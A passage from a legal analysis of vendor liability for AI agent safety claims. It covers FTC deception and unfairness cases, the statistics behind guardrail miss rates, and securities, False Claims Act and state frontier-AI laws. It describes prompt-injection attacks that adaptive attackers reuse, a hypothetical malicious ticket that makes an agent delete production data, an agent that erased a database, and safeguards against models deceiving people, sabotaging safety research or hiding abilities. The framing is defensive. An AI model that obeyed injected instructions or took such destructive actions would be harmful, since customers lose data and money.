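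More FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims seem likely. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 since 2024. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses, which are the main customers for many agents.

The Trump administration has told the FTC not to burden AI innovation unduly, and in December 2025 the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that users could have misused to generate fake reviews. But *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) finds that the FTC still pursues false and unsupported claims about what AI products can do. In its July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, the agency also says that a company may be deceiving customers if it misstates how likely its system is to produce inaccurate outputs.

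### How many tests a 99.9% claim needs

The hypothetical vendor's claim implies that its miss rate, the share of harmful instructions that get through, is at most 0.1%. If the true rate is exactly 0.1% and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is 0.999^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995. A vendor that runs about 3,000 independent tests and sees no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 0.1%. The law doesn't set a confidence level, but 95% is a common scientific convention.

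As a rough rule, the number of tests needed to support a claim is three divided by the claimed miss rate, provided that none fails. A 99% claim needs about 300 tests. Pieces' claim would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations. Testers ran UiPath's agents through more than 2,000 risk scenarios. Even if the agents had passed every scenario, those tests could have supported a claim of only about 99.85%.

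Any misses increase the number of tests the hypothetical vendor would need to support its 99.9% claim, to about 4,700 with one miss and about 10,500 with five.

Testing will usually fail to prove a 99.9% claim if the guardrail only just meets it. A guardrail with a miss rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a miss, compared with about 74% for one with a miss rate of 0.01%. A vendor that wants to prove the claim therefore has a reason to build a guardrail with a miss rate considerably below 0.1%.

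Independent tests are also hard to create. Suppose the vendor's 3,000 tests consist of 100 attacks, each worded 30 ways. If all the versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the vendor has effectively run only 100 tests, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 3%. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had inflated its training data in a similar way. The company claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

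Even when a 99.9% claim is well supported, buyers may get less protection than they expect. If a safeguard misses exactly 0.1% of attacks, a single attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and about 700 attempts give an even chance. This is a serious risk for an agent that reads emails or support tickets from strangers, because sending messages costs an attacker very little.

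### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble the situations customers will face. This can be reasonable for accidental errors, such as an agent misreading an ambiguous request, but it is much less reasonable for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can see what fails and try something else.

An attacker also needs only one instruction that works. Suppose one in 10,000 harmful instructions always gets past the guardrail. A random test of 3,000 would probably include none of these, and the 99.9% claim would be correct for randomly chosen instructions. But an attacker who finds one can reuse it, perhaps against all of the vendor's 1,000 customers, until the vendor fixes the problem.

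Some published defences did well on fixed tests but failed when researchers adapted their attacks to them. Fixed tests also become less informative over time. Once a vendor has trained its guardrail on the test examples, a high score may show only that the guardrail recognises them.

A better test gives skilled people time to attack the product and lets them change their approach as they learn. The vendor can then report how many succeeded and how long it took them. These results don't give a miss rate for all future attacks, because other attackers may have more skill or time.

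A vendor that relies on tests with fixed examples to sell protection against attackers may lack a reasonable basis for its claim, because the tests do not match the product's expected use. Workado had a similar problem when it relied on tests of academic abstracts to sell a tool for marketing copy. The FTC could plausibly challenge the vendor's claim on these grounds, although none of the five cases tested the argument. Nobody can measure a guardrail against every future attacker. A vendor might raise this in its defense, but it is a good reason to make a narrower claim.

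### Where puffery ends

Vendors must substantiate only their objective claims, so the phrase "safety-first" on its own requires no test results. In general, a claim is objective rather than puffery if someone could check whether it is true.

Some claims that sound like ordinary sales talk can be checked. IntelliVision told business customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that this was false because the company's algorithms were not among the top 100 on one measure in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Workado called its tool "one of the most trusted". The FTC quoted that phrase but did not charge the company over it, possibly because trust is much harder to measure than accuracy.

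The claim "industry-leading protection against prompt injection" is more likely to count as puffery while buyers have no accepted way to compare products. If a public benchmark becomes standard, the same phrase could become a factual claim that a low-ranked vendor cannot support. Even "security-first", a phrase the cryptocurrency company Nomad used, can attract the FTC's attention when the engineering behind it is weak.

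### Writing a rate claim that a vendor can defend

Undefined words make a rate claim harder to support. IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias" without explaining what it meant by bias. Ferguson (2024), now the FTC's chairman, argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the company therefore had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of the phrase.

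The claim "blocks 99.9% of harmful instructions" is ambiguous. A customer could take it to cover all the harmful instructions the agent will receive, including new attacks from skilled people, while the vendor may have meant only the examples in its own test set. "Blocks" is also unclear, since some guardrails stop an action and others only flag it for later review.

The vendor could defend a claim like this more easily:

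> In June 2026, an outside lab tested version 4.2 of our agent, on default settings, with 10,000 independently chosen harmful instructions of five listed types. Two led to an unauthorised action. In a separate test, 20 professional testers each had 40 hours to get past the guardrail, and three succeeded. The guardrail also stopped 1.5% of legitimate tasks.

The figures are invented. Two misses in 10,000 tests would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 0.07% for those five types of instruction. The vendor reports the adaptive test separately, so it doesn't imply that the low miss rate applies to a determined attacker. It also reports how much the safeguard disrupts legitimate work. Evolv's customers learned this about their scanners only after buying them.

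The vendor should put this information beside any headline figure, not in fine print. It should link to the definitions and test method, and keep the full records. When it changes the underlying model or the guardrail, it should test again before repeating the claim. Anthropic's results on its harder browser test, for example, differed greatly between older and newer models and safeguards.

A customer who reads that three out of 20 testers got past the safeguard has a good reason to restrict the agent's permissions as well, though a marketing team may not want to publish that result. In the hypothetical case, a login that could not delete production data would have prevented the $2 million loss.

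## Weak engineering behind a security promise: the Nomad case

A vendor that makes no claims about its guardrails can still violate Section 5 if its engineering is bad enough to be unfair. In December 2025 the FTC accused Illusory Systems, a cryptocurrency company that does business as Nomad, of both deception and unfairness. Nomad ran a "security-first" service for moving digital assets, and attackers drained about $186 million from it within hours. Nomad did not sell AI agents, but most of the engineering failures the FTC described have a close equivalent in an agent product.

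### The unfairness test

Congress wrote the current three-part test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

The FTC once had more freedom. In 1978 it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which shut down for several days, as Judge Tjoflat recounts in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). In 1980 the FTC stopped treating immorality as a separate ground for unfairness and made consumer injury its main concern.

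The leading decision on unfairness and computer security is the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), which concerned a hotel company. The judges described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis, much like the one courts use in negligence cases. It weighs the probability and size of the harm that consumers cannot avoid, given the company's level of security, against what stronger security would cost consumers.

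Suppose the hypothetical vendor had never claimed that its agent needs approval to delete production data. The customer's $2 million loss would still be substantial. An approval step only for deletions would delay customers rarely, and only by a few seconds, so leaving it out has little benefit. The vendor's best defence would be that the customer could have avoided the loss by giving the agent a read-only login. This defence would be fairly strong if the vendor's setup guide had explained the risk, but much weaker if the agent needed delete access to do the work the vendor advertised.

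A false promise undermines this defence. Wyndham's privacy policy told customers that it followed "industry standard practices", and the FTC argued that they therefore had no reason to book with another hotel chain. The Third Circuit found this argument plausible, but did not decide whether customers could have avoided the harm if there had been no policy. Similarly, a business told that an agent "cannot delete production data without human approval" has less reason to restrict the agent's login. If the claim were false, it would help the FTC prove unfairness as well as deception.

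### How Nomad lost its users' money

Nomad ran a token bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains (separate shared ledgers of who owns which assets). When a user sent assets to the bridge, it locked them and issued an equivalent amount on the destination blockchain. The bridge ran on smart contracts, programs that run automatically when certain conditions are met. Like AI agents, they could take irreversible actions without a person approving each one.

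According to the FTC's complaint, Nomad called itself "security-first" and quoted its chief executive on social media as saying "We're secure... period". Nomad also told users that a single honest "watcher", a participant that checks transactions, could prevent fraud and keep the whole system safe.

On June 21, 2022, Nomad updated a smart contract in response to a security audit. Because of how the new code interacted with an existing entry in the contract's setup data, the contract would carry out any message it had not already processed, including a request to withdraw other people's assets. Attackers began to exploit the flaw on August 1. Others copied the method, and hundreds of near-identical transactions emptied Nomad's bridge. Some people took assets to protect them and gave them back. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, but its users lost more than $100 million.

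The FTC alleged that Nomad had mostly tested whether its contracts accepted valid messages and had not tested whether they would also accept certain invalid ones, the kind of error that emptied the bridge. Months earlier, an engineer had told the chief executive that the rush to release code was preventing proper testing and had already let a serious flaw reach users.

Nomad also had no adequate automated system for detecting unusual transactions. A social media user alerted the company to the attack, and its lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake.

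Nomad had no quick way to stop the bridge. One of its marketing pages had mentioned the "absurdity of letting $100M exit in one transaction without any circuit breakers". A senior engineer had also proposed circuit breakers to the chief operating officer and others, but Nomad never built them. During the attack, an engineer on a plane sent snippets of code by chat to the incident manager on duty, and the company shut down the bridge only after it was empty.

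The FTC also faulted Nomad for having too few security staff, no written security plan and no clear process for handling vulnerability reports. An engineer found that 36 of the wallets used by its watchers were running low on funds and warned management that the company should have automated top-ups. After an earlier bug in Nomad's web interface cost a user money, an employee suggested reimbursing the user. Executives refused because more people would then make claims, and the chief operating officer agreed because "there are no guarantees of safety".

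Unfairness does not require intent, but these warnings make it hard for Nomad to argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that nobody knew of a better design. The FTC also alleged that readily available, relatively low-cost measures could have prevented or reduced the failures, which bears directly on the cost-benefit test.

### The charges and the settlement

The unfairness count covers Nomad's failure to use reasonable software development practices. The deception count alleges that Nomad's advertising implied the company used secure development practices when it did not. The FTC therefore treated Nomad's general security claims as a claim about its development process, which the agency could check against the company's testing records.

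The hypothetical vendor's "safety-first" slogan could become risky in the same way if the vendor had barely tested its guardrails. However, Nomad's marketing went well beyond slogans, explaining how the system would prevent fraud and stressing thorough testing. Nomad also settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has decided whether "security-first" by itself implies anything about how a company tests its code.

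The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* would bar Nomad from misrepresenting its development practices or how well it protects users' assets. If Nomad operates a service of this kind, it would need a security programme that includes secure development and testing, monitoring for unusual activity, and a test of its safeguards at least once a year. The order would also require outside assessments and annual certification, much like Zoom's, but would last 10 years instead of 20.

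The most useful term for agent vendors covers systems that allow irrevocable actions. Nomad would need a way to quickly pause or limit such a system when it behaves unexpectedly, until the company can deploy a fix. If this is technically infeasible, the responsible executive would have to explain why in a sworn statement. The FTC wrote this term with fund transfers in mind, but it would equally suit an agent that deletes databases or makes payments.

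The settlement does little to compensate users. Nomad would return what it had already recovered but pay nothing towards the remaining losses, so the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025) is accurate only in a narrow sense.

The order may not be final. The FTC accepted it subject to final approval and invited public comments until January 20, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), but does not appear to have announced final approval since. Nomad agreed to follow the terms from the day it signed, but the FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $51,744 per violation only once the order is final.

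### Applying the case to an agent

| Alleged failure at Nomad | Equivalent in an agent product | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Tests mostly covered valid inputs | Testing the agent on ordinary tasks but not on hidden malicious instructions | No set of tests can cover every instruction an attacker might write |
| No adequate automated detection | No automatic check on deletions, payments or bulk changes | One action may do all the damage before anyone can respond |
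| No kill switch | No way to suspend the agent, or its riskiest actions, for all customers | The vendor may not control an agent that runs on a customer's computers |
| Poor incident response | No clear channel for reports of failed guardrails, and nobody ready to act on them | This comparison is close |

The clearest lesson is that vendors need adversarial testing. The support ticket in the hypothetical case is an invalid input in much the same sense as the messages that emptied the bridge, because the system should have refused to act on it. A vendor that has tested its agent only on genuine support tickets has not tested whether it refuses invalid ones.

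But a passing test proves less for an agent. A smart contract does the same thing each time it gets the same message under the same conditions, so one good test can expose a flaw and confirm the repair. A trained safeguard may refuse a malicious instruction 99 times and follow it on the hundredth, or refuse one wording and accept another. A vendor can therefore test an agent carefully and still suffer a breach, so the breach alone would be poor evidence of unfair engineering. Permission limits are much more like Nomad's code, because a vendor can check whether a login allows deletions and has little excuse for not checking.

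Monitoring is harder to apply to AI agents. The attack on Nomad took hours and involved hundreds of similar transactions, so an alarm and a kill switch might have saved much of the money. In the Cursor incident described earlier, the agent erased a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for an alert to a human operator to help. The vendor would need a check that runs before the action, or a delay that makes the action reversible, such as keeping deleted data for 30 days.

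An emergency stop would still help the vendor's other customers. In the hypothetical case, if an attacker could reuse the malicious ticket against all 1,000 customers and each lost $2 million, losses would total $2 billion. Suspending deletions for every customer after the first ten losses would limit the total to $20 million. The FTC could reasonably ask why a vendor that hosts its own agents had no emergency stop.

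The comparison has two broader problems. First, the FTC repeatedly accused Nomad of ignoring "widely-accepted" practices, and software companies have used unit tests for decades, but there is much less agreement about how to test an agent against prompt injection or how low its failure rate should be. Second, Nomad's users could not change or restrict how the bridge worked, whereas a business often decides what its agent can access. A large company with its own security team would find it especially hard to show that it could not have avoided the harm.

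Both problems matter less when a vendor takes no precautions. In Wyndham, the FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points in its network, not that its firewalls were weak. An agent vendor that never tested for prompt injection would be in a similar position, while one whose well-tested filter misses 1% of attacks would have a much better defence.

### What courts have decided about poor security

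Wyndham is the strongest authority for the FTC's approach. Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took card details from more than 619,000 consumers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", after the system's developer.

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself. The Third Circuit found no support for this principle and noted that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when someone else is the more direct cause. An agent vendor would probably fail with the same argument about prompt injection, because vendors publish their own test results on these attacks and would struggle to show that they were unforeseeable.

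Wyndham also argued that the FTC had never specified which security measures the law required. The judges accepted that there would be borderline cases, but held that a company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unfair. They thought the FTC's earlier complaints against other companies could help a company foresee this, but agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were of little use, because they admit no liability and mostly set rules for the future. On this reasoning, the failures listed in the Nomad complaint give an agent vendor better notice of its legal duties than the settlement terms do.

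The judges took the FTC's allegations as true and refused to dismiss the unfairness claim, but they did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair. The parties settled in December 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FTC v. Wyndham Hotels Resorts LLC*.

Three years later the FTC lost a case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had tested for cancer. Contrary to company policy, an employee's computer had a file-sharing program that exposed a file with personal information on 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. LabMD asked the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, to review the order.

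Tjoflat, writing for the court, traced the FTC's standard to the law of negligence and assumed, without deciding, that negligent security could be unfair. But the court vacated the order because the order did not prohibit any specific act. If the FTC accused LabMD of breaking the order by leaving out some safeguard, one qualified expert might testify that a reasonable programme needs the safeguard, and another that it does not. A judge could not determine from the order which expert was right, so the FTC could not prove a violation.

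The decision threatened a standard part of FTC settlements, the requirement for a comprehensive security or privacy programme. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Significantly Restrains FTC's Remedial Powers in Data Security* (2018) that such requirements had become common over the previous 16 years. A company that settles usually gives up its right to challenge the order, as Nomad did, but the FTC must still prove any later violation. If a company instead contests an order, it can ask for review in any circuit where it does business, so a vendor with customers across the country could choose the Eleventh.

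The LabMD decision gives the FTC a reason to write more specific orders. Nomad's order still includes the vague phrase "secure software development and testing practices", but a judge could tell fairly easily whether Nomad has a way to pause its system. An order telling an agent vendor to "maintain reasonable guardrails" would be open to the same objection as LabMD's order, while a ban on giving the agent a login that can delete production data without a person's approval would avoid it. The FTC may therefore find permission limits easier to enforce than improvements to a model's training, even where better training would prevent more harm.

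### Rytr and misuse by customers

A separate limit applies when a customer deliberately uses a product to harm other people. Rytr sold more than 40 AI writing tools, one of which drafted product reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive consumers, and that offering the review tool was unfair. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering it.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the FTC had not identified any false review published using the tool. People could also use it to draft honest reviews. He argued that the theory behind the deception charge would cover pencils, printers and smartphones, because someone might use them to deceive. In his view, the supplier of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the particular customer will use it to break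 the law.

Holyoak objected to the unfairness charge in a separate dissent. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* explains that she criticised the majority for failing to show consumer harm or to weigh the tool's benefits.

The FTC accepted these arguments after Ferguson became chairman. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the complaint against Rytr had not shown any likely injury, let alone a substantial one. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* dates the decision to December 22, 2025, six days after the Nomad settlement became public. The same two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted for both the decision and the settlement.

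The two decisions are consistent. Nomad's own users lost money because of flaws in code that Nomad controlled, whereas the FTC had only speculated that Rytr's customers might deceive someone else. The hypothetical deletion is much closer to Nomad because, although an attacker sent the malicious ticket, the victim was the vendor's own customer and the vendor had designed the missing safeguard.

Rytr would help the vendor more if a customer used the vendor's agent to run a scam. Under Ferguson's reasoning, the vendor would not be liable merely because its agent could send fraudulent emails. Its position would be weaker if it kept serving a customer after receiving credible complaints that the customer was using the agent for fraud. An agent vendor may learn about misuse more easily than a pencil maker, because it often keeps logs of what its product did.

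The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* that the FTC will now require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its unfairness power. The statute also covers likely harm, so a future commission could act earlier. For now, the FTC probably won't act against a vendor with poor guardrails until someone suffers a loss, unless the vendor has made a false safety claim.

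## Safety statements to investors, government buyers and AI regulators

Investors may read a vendor's claims about its guardrails before buying shares, and a government agency may rely on them when it pays an invoice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also ban false safety statements by the developers of the largest AI models. These laws differ most in what the company must have known and how much a false statement costs it.

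| Audience | Law | Who can sue | What the company must have known | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Section 5 | FTC | Nothing | Usually no penalty for a first violation |
| Investors | Securities fraud | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); investors | Usually that the statement was false, or it was reckless | Penalties; investors' losses |
| Federal agencies | False Claims Act | Justice Department; whistleblowers | That the claim was false, or it was reckless or deliberately ignorant | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim |
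| AI regulators | SB 53; RAISE Act | State attorney general | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

### Investors and the SolarWinds case

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that businesses and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 the company disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion's updates. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

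The SEC relied heavily on a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, in which the company told customers that it followed a recognised cybersecurity framework, developed software securely, monitored its network, enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights they did not need and that the company often broke its own password rules, for example by using the password "solarwinds123".

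In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, let the SEC's fraud claim over SolarWinds's Security Statement proceed. The statement's assertions about access and passwords were specific enough to check, and the SEC had pointed to internal messages and presentations in which staff described the problems. SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, not investors, but the judge rejected this because investors could read the website too.

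Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's other claims. He treated general praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as puffery. He found the risk warnings in its investor filings adequate, and thought the SEC was using hindsight to criticise the company's first disclosures about the attack. He also ruled that the SEC could not apply a rule on internal accounting controls to cybersecurity, because the rule concerns financial accounting.

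An agent vendor's documentation is much like the Security Statement. If the hypothetical vendor sold shares to the public, its claim that the agent "cannot delete production data without human approval" could support a fraud case even though the vendor wrote it for customers. The phrase "safety-first" alone probably could not support one. The SEC would usually have to show that the vendor knew the approval claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Recklessness may be easier to show for an architecture claim like this one than for a rate claim, because an engineer can look up an agent's permissions in minutes.

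The SolarWinds case ended without a decision on whether the company had committed fraud. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), the parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. In November the SEC permanently dropped its remaining claims. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and gave up only potential claims against the SEC and the United States over the litigation. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as discretionary and not necessarily a reflection of the agency's position on other cases. The 2024 ruling is a useful guide to how a judge may read a security page, but it does not bind other courts.

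Private investors can sue even if the SEC does not. SolarWinds' shareholders settled a class action for $26 million in 2022. Investors must prove more than the SEC does, including that they relied on the false statement and lost money when the truth came out. Courts often presume reliance if the shares trade on an efficient market, because the price should reflect public information.

Investors' losses can be much larger than customers' losses. Suppose the stock market values the hypothetical vendor at $600 million, ten times its annual revenue from 1,000 customers paying $60,000 each. If news of the deletion and the false approval claim cut its share price by 10%, shareholders would lose $60 million, or 30 times the customer's $2 million loss. Only those who bought shares while the false claim was inflating the price could seek damages, and they usually settle for a fraction of their losses.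 The customer would get nothing from such a suit.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided an investor suit over false claims about an AI agent's guardrails.

### Government buyers and the False Claims Act

A company violates the False Claims Act if it knowingly uses a false statement to obtain federal money and the statement is material to the payment. The government does not have to prove that the company intended to defraud it. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth both count as knowledge, but an honest mistake does not.

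The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. Each invoice can count as a separate claim. A whistleblower can also sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Cisco's 2019 settlement resolved an early False Claims Act case over insecure technology. Cisco had sold government agencies video surveillance software with flaws that could let an intruder take control of the system. James Glenn, who worked for a Danish partner of Cisco, reported the flaws in 2008, but Cisco kept selling the software for years. Glenn filed a whistleblower suit, and Cisco paid $8.6 million to the federal government and a group of states. Cisco said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws to break into a customer's system.

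Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in July 2025. The Justice Department alleged that from 2016 to 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities, lacked an adequate product security programme, and falsely represented that its software met cybersecurity standards. The department maintained that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not a breach occurred. A former Illumina director who brought the case as a whistleblower received $1.9 million.

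Both companies settled without admitting liability, so neither case produced a ruling that a company can be liable without a security breach. But the government's position fits the text of the Act, which concerns false claims for payment. An agency that pays for a secure product and gets an insecure one has received less than it paid for, even if nobody attacks the product.

Suppose a federal agency paid the hypothetical vendor $60,000 a year for three years, in monthly instalments, and the agent was worthless to it without the promised approval step. If the vendor knew that the approval claim was false, it would owe $540,000 in damages, three times what the agency paid. Penalties on the 36 invoices would add between about $500,000 and $1 million. The vendor could owe more than $1.5 million on a contract that brought in $180,000. If the agent was still useful to the agency, the damages would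 be lower, but the penalties would be the same.

The vendor's best defence might be that the agency knew about the problem. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence the violation was not material. A vendor that discloses the limits of its guardrails to an agency in writing is therefore in a much better position than one that hides them.

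The limits on FTC refunds can discourage a vendor from looking for faults in its guardrails. The False Claims Act encourages vendors to look, because it treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them. Its whistleblower rewards also encourage engineers to report a false claim that their managers have ignored. The Act probably creates the strongest financial incentive for honesty among the laws in this section, but it applies only to vendors that receive government money.

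### State bans on false AI safety statements

SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million are large frontier developers. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about their compliance.

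New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly identical bans from January 1, 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Most agent vendors are therefore exempt. A vendor that fine-tunes another company's frontier model may not be, because both laws count the computing power used for the original training as well as for later changes.

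The laws also cover only very large risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specified conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A claim that an agent "cannot delete production data without human approval" would not normally be about catastrophic risk, even if a frontier developer made it.

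Both states exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but careless statement is therefore still illegal. The exemption makes their laws more lenient than Section 5, under which even a reasonable mistake can be deceptive.

The penalties are small for large frontier developers. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million. A California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. The penalties apply only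 to large frontier developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones.

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Customers cannot sue under the RAISE Act for a false statement, but neither law prevents them from suing under other laws. SB 53 protects employees who report violations but, unlike the False Claims Act, does not offer them a share of the penalty.

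A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The objection is partly right about interviews and blog posts, but large developers cannot avoid the subject entirely, because they must publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They are more likely to write vague frameworks, since SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. New York requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", which may limit the vagueness somewhat.

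The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned OpenAI's framework, which was vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

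OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

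OpenAI's explanation might qualify its statements about compliance for the good-faith exemption, if its reading of the framework was reasonable. But the exemption covers only statements, and failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required. A developer can avoid this problem by clarifying its framework before it releases a model.

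California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 since. When the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by its agents, the caption of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. Those older laws do not require a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 and the RAISE Act may also face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

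### Voluntary pledges

A company can also become liable for a safety promise that no law required it to make. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to AI safety commitments at the White House. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce these commitments as representations to consumers. A company that breaks a public promise may have misled people who relied on it.

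The FTC has used this reasoning before, in many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. Joining either programme was voluntary, but any public claim of compliance had to be true.

The argument works better for some of the 2023 commitments than for others. The companies agreed to test their systems internally and externally for certain risks, and to publicly report the systems' capabilities and limitations. The FTC could check whether a company had done so. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken the commitment to "prioritise" research. Some companies also published the commitments on their own websites, which makes it easier to treat them as statements to customers and not just to the government.

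The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the 2023 commitments. A company might argue that the commitments have expired, because the companies intended them to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. It is unclear whether a state law such as SB 53 would count as such a regulation.

Technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House on September 29, 2026, one day before the FTC's investigation of AI companies became public, as Ruberry reported in *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (2026). The liability such an accord creates depends on its wording and how the signatories use it. A promise to test every agent for prompt injection before release would be fairly easy to enforce, especially if a vendor repeated it in its sales material, but a general promise to develop AI responsibly would probably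 be puffery.

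## Suing on the promise: warranty, misrepresentation and contract limits

Penalties under the False Claims Act and the state AI laws go mostly to governments, so a customer that lost money by believing a false safety claim usually has to bring its own suit for breach of warranty or misrepresentation. US courts have allowed such suits over absolute safety promises since at least 1932. The harder problem for most business customers is the contract, because vendors usually cap their liability in it.

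### What a customer has to prove

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which almost every state applies to sales of goods, a seller's factual statement about a product is an express warranty if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller does not have to call the statement a warranty or know that it is false. Courts and commentators disagree about whether the buyer must have relied on the statement. Under the Code's official comments, a seller's statements are presumed to be part of the bargain unless the seller shows otherwise, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975).

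The Code may not cover an agent that customers use over the internet, because providing access to it looks more like a service than a sale of goods. Ordinary contract law would still enforce a promise about how the service works if the promise is in the contract.

Fraud is harder to prove because the customer must show that the vendor made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or was reckless about its truth, and meant the customer to rely on it. The customer must also show that it reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. A vendor that published "blocks 99.9% of harmful instructions" without running any tests might be reckless even if nobody there thought the figure was wrong.

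Negligent misrepresentation covers careless false statements. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, has separate rules for physical harm (section 311) and financial loss (section 552). Section 552 applies to information that a business supplies to guide other people's business decisions. It protects only the person or limited group that the business meant to guide, or knew its client meant to guide.

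Section 402B of the Restatement makes sellers strictly liable for publicly misstating an important fact about their goods. Even an honest and careful seller is liable, but only for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement.

| Claim | Fault required | Loss covered | Contract with the seller required? |
|---|---|---|---|
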